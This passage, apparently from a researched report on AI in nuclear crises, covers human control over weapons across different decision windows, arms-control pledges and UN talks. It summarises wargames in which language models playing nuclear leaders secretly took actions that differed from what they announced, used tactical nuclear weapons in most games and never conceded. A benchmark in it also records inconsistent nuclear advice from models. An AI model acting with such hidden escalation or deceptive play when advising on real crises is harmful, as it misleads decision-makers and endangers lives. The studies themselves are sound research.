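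If the machine were real, it would change who had time to decide. Putin's time to decide would end when he switched it on, unless he kept a way to override it. NATO's leaders might have days to decide whether to attack. But if Russian sensors then misidentified an exercise as the start of that attack, nobody in Moscow would have even Blair's seven minutes to decide.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

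A machine that launches automatically leaves little room for advice, but a leader with minutes or days to decide might consult a language model. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how such models behave by having them play the leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns.

Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Choosing a nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps,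 and the opponent wasn't told that the escalation was unintended.

In 9 games the models had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12 they were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns. The table leaves out the games that each model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
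| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Without one, its highest action in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, it typically threatened the enemy's cities or gave a final warning before a strategic strike. Payne thinks that training had made the model cautious, but that it became less cautious when waiting meant certain defeat.

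The sample of games is too small to be confident about the win rates. If deadlines made no difference and each game were independent, chance would still produce a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's about 6 per cent of the time.

The deadline games also had different stories from the games without deadlines, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the models were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the destruction of their government and that they must consider all options. Either story could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

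Another problem is the scoring, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and whoever held more at the deadline won. A player who was behind on the last turn therefore had little to lose by escalating, whereas a real leader would still have a country to protect afterward. The models also had as long to think on the last turn as on the first. At most, the games show how models behave as their last chance to act approaches, not how they behave with only minutes to think.

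At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced 380,560 answers.

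The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of their escalation answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea, and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States.

Some of the gap between 2 per cent and 95 per cent comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nuclear use would occur in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the more extreme stories and how each side reacted to the other.

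The benchmark did not include deadlines. The closest it came was adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

For a leader short of time, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once might not notice the inconsistency, and asking again could produce contradictory advice and take up minutes in deciding which answer to trust. But consistency doesn't make a model safe, since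 Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

These results can't predict what a president would do. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Payne's players were AI models with no fear of dying. The results also don't show how a military system would perform, because such a system would have its own instructions, documents and software, and a staff who could question or ignore its advice. Payne expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested.

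Simulations in which models play each other also can't show whether AI would give a president the twelve minutes in the earlier calculation. A useful test would have warning officers and a stand-in president respond in real time to simulated attacks and false alarms, with and without the software. Researchers would then measure how much of the time saved the stand-in spent deciding.

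## What forms of human control fit the time available?

Faster software might give a president a few more minutes, but it can't delay a missile that will hit a ship in 20 seconds. People can control both situations if they act at the right moment. If a weapon acts within seconds, people have to set its limits before switching it on. If there are a few minutes, a person can approve or stop an action. If there are hours, leaders can consult advisers and talk to the other side.

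### Seconds: limits set in advance

Ford (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that whether a machine should fire without approval depends on the circumstances. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, gives the example of a ship's gun set to automatic in mid-ocean, with several missiles approaching and no civilians nearby. The automatic setting would be far more dangerous under an airline route.

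Crews can limit the kinds of target a weapon attacks. A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship will ignore most airliners, but it will also ignore a missile slower than its minimum speed. Such limits work poorly when the targets are people, because a soldier who is surrendering can look much like one who is fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on any whose effects are unpredictable, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

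Limits on area and duration matter most for weapons that search for their targets. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour and its sensor covers a strip 2 kilometres wide, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour, and that every 500 square kilometres contain, on average, one harmless object that the software would mistake for a target. In half an hour the drone has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one such object. In five hours the chance is 86 per cent. The commander's information about the area also stays current during a short flight. These limits can fail if jamming sends the drone off course or if civilians move into the area after launch. A very short flight may also end before the drone finds a real target.

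A limit on shots reduces the harm a system can do before a slow supervisor intervenes. In the earlier example, an air defence system made six engagements during the supervisor's 12-second delay. If it had to stop after two and wait for someone to renew its permission, it could make at most two mistakes in that time. But an attacker could use up the two shots with cheap drones and then send a missile. Crews expecting a large attack would therefore want a high limit, which gives less protection if the system malfunctions.

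Testing shows whether a system obeys its limits, but it takes a great many tests to show that failures are rare. After *n* realistic tests without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

**3 ÷ *n***

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 clean tests, the system might still fail 1 per cent of the time, and getting the figure down to one in a thousand takes 3,000. A software update can make the old results less relevant. An enemy will also try things that the testers didn't. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

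Pre-authorisation means giving permission in advance to act under stated conditions. It lets people decide while they still have time to think, but before they know the facts. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but an officer with a broken communications link might have had to judge whether the conditions applied. Pre-authorisation is safer when it expires soon and depends on conditions that sensors can measure, such as an approaching missile. A condition such as "the enemy is hostile" leaves the hardest judgement to the machine.

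### What if only one side pauses?

An automatic pause stops a system after a set number of actions, or when something unusual happens, until a person restarts it. In the 2010 flash crash, a futures exchange paused trading in one contract for all traders, but a navy can pause only its own weapons.

The danger of pausing alone depends on what the navy pauses. A ship that switches off its defences may be hit, but one that delays only its return fire gives up much less. In the earlier encounter between two destroyers, a missile took 67 seconds to arrive, detection took one second and launching a reply took six. The captain could therefore hold return fire for

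**67 − 1 − 6 = 60 seconds**

and still launch before the first missile arrived. If the missile flew at 700 metres per second, the safe pause would be about 22 seconds.

A pause by one side alone can also end an exchange that began by mistake. Each salvo in that encounter was an automatic reply to the one before, and the ships launched 16 anti-ship missiles in all. If destroyer A had limited itself to one automatic salvo, the ships would have launched only six, because B's system would have had nothing more to respond to.

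If B were attacking deliberately, it would keep firing despite A's pause. A's captain would still have up to a minute to order a reply while the defences kept running. A pause is most dangerous when an enemy can trigger it, for example by feeding the system strange signals just before an attack. If the pause also covered defensive fire, it would then help the attacker.

### Minutes: approving or stopping an action

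When people have minutes to decide, the number of requests often matters more than the speed of each one. Ford cites press reports that an operator using Maven, the American targeting system, can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, up from 30 without it. This leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether the approvals are careless, and that the system may instead make people better at choosing targets.

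A commander can work out how many reviewers a given pace requires:

**reviewers = requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60**

If a proper check takes five minutes, handling 80 requests an hour takes seven reviewers. With only two, the commander has to cut the pace to 24 an hour. The software could instead send fewer requests by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss some real targets or threats. That is usually acceptable for planned strikes. For missile warning, staff need to see weaker signals too, so it is better for them to settle most alarms before calling a leader.

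Extra minutes help only if reviewers use them to look at evidence the machine didn't rely on. Reviewers also need to be able to say no without being punished for the delay.

Designers must also decide what the system does if nobody answers a request to approve an attack. If it holds fire, a busy or absent officer prevents the attack, and if it fires, silence counts as approval. Holding fire makes sense for a planned air strike but could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. Nobody was operating USS Stark's gun when missiles killed members of its crew in 1987.

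Ford thinks AI could improve a president's choices in a nuclear attack. The president has only a few prepared options, and software might quickly estimate the effects of sparing some targets or adding others. He compares this with the help a president would have in those minutes, which is far less than experts could give with days to work. Kimball (2026) opposes this use in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that a leader under stress would trust a menu of responses written by an algorithm.

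Planners could test part of Ford's idea before a crisis by comparing the software's casualty estimates with their own. They couldn't test its predictions of an enemy leader's reaction this way. Ford expects machines to be bad at managing deterrence and escalation, so the software would be most useful if it estimated damage and people predicted the enemy leader's reaction.

### Hours: consulting and negotiating

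Chambers and colleagues think the most likely nuclear decision would come after an enemy had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. Leaders might have hours or days to make it. They would want to know how much damage had been done, why the enemy had struck and how allies were reacting. Chambers and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand what information officials need and how soon, so that they don't spend the first hours working this out. Leaders would still feel some pressure to act, because the enemy might strike again, the battle might get worse or allies might lose their nerve.

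They could also talk to the enemy, if someone answers. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a new channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also set up a dialogue on AI risks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

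The United States and China were still building the channel that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing it as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

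Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. That could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would be far too slow to use while two ships were firing at each other, but it could help in the hours afterwards if the governments agreed to use it for military incidents. Either government could still refuse to answer, as the balloon incident of 2023 showed.

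### Four ways to relieve pressure on a president

For nuclear forces, Chambers and colleagues identified four ways to reduce the pressure of a short decision window:

1. Give the president more time to gather information and deliberate.
2. Make better use of the time there is.
3. Reduce the need to decide quickly.
4. Remove the option of deciding quickly, in some or all situations.

They recommend the first three and reject the fourth.

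Even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes during an ICBM attack, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues see more promise in noticing an enemy's preparations before it launches anything. American analysts used to follow the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to spot changes, but this skill declined after the Cold War. If analysts noticed preparations a day early, officials could meet to discuss the options before any missile was in the air. A false alarm at that stage would mostly lead to some unnecessary planning, though American forces might alarm the enemy if they also began to move.

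Practice is a simple way to make better use of the available minutes. Senior advisers usually have little experience with nuclear decisions, so Chambers and colleagues propose a crisis handbook and yearly exercises, with a former politician playing the president if the real one is too busy. They also say the procedures should not push a president towards launching. By 2019 officials had already made the scripts for the president's calls with advisers more conversational and had begun to practise for more situations than an all-out attack. These measures don't help if the president can't reach the advisers in time.

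Stronger command systems and weapons that are harder to destroy make waiting less risky. The Obama administration considered mobile ICBMs for this reason but kept the missiles in silos. Non-nuclear missiles could give a president another way to hit urgent targets, though rivals might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

Chambers and colleagues would keep the ability to launch quickly because they see three uses for it:

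- **Restoring deterrence.** After an enemy has used a nuclear weapon, a fairly quick reply might persuade it not to use another.
- **Limiting damage.** The United States might destroy some enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. North Korea's are the most likely example.
- **Firing before impact.** The United States might launch its ICBMs before an attack destroys them.

They consider the third situation the least likely and the most dangerous. They think the option deters an attack partly because an attacker can't predict what a president would do with only minutes to think.

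They judge a massive launch on a false warning to be extremely unlikely, because staff had caught every past false alarm before a president had to decide whether to launch. They worry more about leaders misreading a real conflict. They rely largely on official documents, 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and they acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. Many of the people interviewed were current or former officials who had worked on nuclear policy, and this may have made them more confident in the system.

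The second use may become less important. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), NBC News reported in August that Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review, wants less emphasis on limiting damage and more options for using nuclear weapons in a regional war. A president could have hours to decide whether to use those options, but might have to make such decisions more often.

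### The case for waiting

Critics such as Blair would give up launch under attack. A president who rides out the attack no longer has to decide in seven minutes. The decision can wait as long as someone with authority can still reach the surviving forces, which could be days or weeks. But the attack might destroy most of the roughly 400 ICBMs in their silos.

A president could make this promise publicly or give the order in secret. Chambers and colleagues warn that a secret change would probably leak and that a public one would weaken deterrence. But as long as the missiles can still launch quickly, an attacker would have to consider that the president might break the promise, so some deterrence would remain.

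Taking missiles off alert goes further, because crews make a physical change that takes hours or days to reverse. No one could fire those missiles within minutes of a false alarm. The main objection is that a crisis could start a race to make them ready again. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review and a bipartisan commission led by William Perry and James Schlesinger both rejected taking missiles off alert. The review warned that an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready.

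Suppose a rival secretly starts preparing its missiles first. It then has an advantage for

**time until you notice + your preparation time − its preparation time**

If both sides need the same time to prepare and you notice six hours after the rival starts, the rival has a six-hour advantage, whether preparation takes 24 hours or 72. Early detection therefore matters more than a long preparation time, which makes inspections an important part of any agreement.

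If only one side takes its missiles off alert, its rival can attack the silos at any time without preparation. The side that acted alone has also removed only its own risk of launching by mistake. If the United States acted alone, Russian officers could still misread a radar track and fire at it.

Submarines make both problems less serious. A rival gains little from a six-hour advantage if it can't find the submarines that would retaliate. Chambers and colleagues agree that Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy a large part of the American force without much better ways to track submarines on patrol. This is the strongest point in the critics' favour. A president would feel strong pressure to launch the ICBMs only if a rival's attack seemed likely to succeed, and the submarines make success very unlikely.

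Chambers and colleagues reply that the silos force an attacker to hit hundreds of targets spread over a large area. That supports keeping the silos but gives little reason to launch from them early, since an attacker has to target them whether or not the president plans to wait. The remaining argument for early launch is that it creates extra doubt in Moscow, but neither side of the debate has measured how much that doubt adds to the threat from submarines.

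Submarines can retaliate only if an order still reaches them, so supporters and critics of early launch both have reason to want communications and a line of succession that would survive an attack.

### What the official rules require

The Department of Defense's main rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean approving each shot. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Such limits, set in advance, suit weapons that act within seconds.

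The directive leaves the Pentagon plenty of freedom. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear earlier, was a Pentagon official at the time of the 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

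The 2023 text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Otherwise a military could follow strict rules for its drones while its officers rushed their review of the targets its software proposed.

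Congress declared in section 1638 of the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association also records statements that the United States, Russia and India made in 2026.

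| Rule or statement | What people must do | Time to decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Use "appropriate" judgement, often in advance | No minimum, but attacks have limits on time and area | Realistic testing of the weapon |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | Act to carry out the president's decision | No minimum | No standard in the clause on human action |
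| Biden and Xi (2024) | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No minimum | No standard |
| United States (May 2026) | Stay "in the loop" when informing the president and carrying out the decision | No minimum | A person takes part, but with no standard for checking |
| Russia (2026) | Play a "decisive role", with oversight by top leaders | No minimum | No standard |
| India (February 2026) | Control decisions about nuclear weapons | No minimum | No standard |

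The American statement of 2026 goes further than the one by Biden and Xi because it covers the information that reaches the president. A commitment that France made with Britain and the United States in 2022, and referred to in 2026, also covers the information behind a decision. Even so, a president who had ten seconds to approve a launch on the basis of one faulty satellite could satisfy every nuclear statement in the table, because the statements guarantee human approval but not enough time or good evidence.

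Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", arguing that leaders are unlikely to hand their most important decision to a computer anyway. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an exception. He sees a greater danger in conventional war. AI that picks targets to win a battle might select a command centre that also controls nuclear weapons, and the enemy could then fear that it was about to lose those weapons.

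This is a good reason to worry about more than launch authority, but not to drop the pledges. States give up little by making them, and Ford's views show that they could still matter. He thinks there may be some logic in fully autonomous nuclear targeting once an all-out nuclear war has begun, which he admits would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi said. To reduce the danger he considers more likely, a military could keep a list of command centres that its software may not propose as targets. The list wouldn't protect a centre if intelligence officers didn't know it had a nuclear role.

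### Votes and talks at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, demanding human control and oversight of these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against.

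The American, British and French votes look odd because those governments had promised three years earlier to keep people in control. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope or its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons. They declined to let the General Assembly demand internationally what they had promised nationally, and even a successful resolution would not have been legally binding on them.

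A year later, 75 countries repeated the call for human control at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear states stayed away, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported.

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons in general take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

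On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years working out an "instrument". A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". But the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

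The outcome keeps the subject under discussion but doesn't yet limit any weapon. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officials think countries should prepare to negotiate in another forum, where no single state could block a deal. Campaigners took this route to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, so an agreement on autonomous weapons reached in the same way might leave out the countries that build the most advanced of these weapons.

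### Firebreaks and the problem of checking

The Arms Control Association has a project on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from starting or escalating a nuclear conflict without human approval. Kimball proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems that can order a launch, so that a person would have to carry the warning from one to the other. He would also keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets.

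A physical gap protects well against a software fault that might otherwise send an order, but not against a convincing false warning, because the person in the gap may believe it. The gap also gives that person no extra time. Kimball addresses the lack of time with a separate proposal that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A country that adopted only the physical gap could still leave its president seven minutes to decide.

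In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) recommends regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits of their safeguards. Governments would resist showing outsiders how their command systems work, since an enemy could use the same information to attack those systems. A narrower audit might cover training records and drill results, including how long officers took to check a false warning.

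Software is also much harder to verify than missiles. Kimball suggests freezing the number of nuclear launchers, which countries could monitor from a distance. But satellites can't show whether a computer in a bunker is advising an officer or replacing one, and an inspector who approved the computer's software couldn't be sure that it was still running the next day.

Some measures that give leaders more time are easier to check. One is removing the warheads from missiles, since crews would need hours or days to put them back. Under New START, the American–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit missile bases and count the warheads on selected missiles, until the visits stopped in 2020. Inspectors with similar access could confirm that a missile's warheads had been removed.
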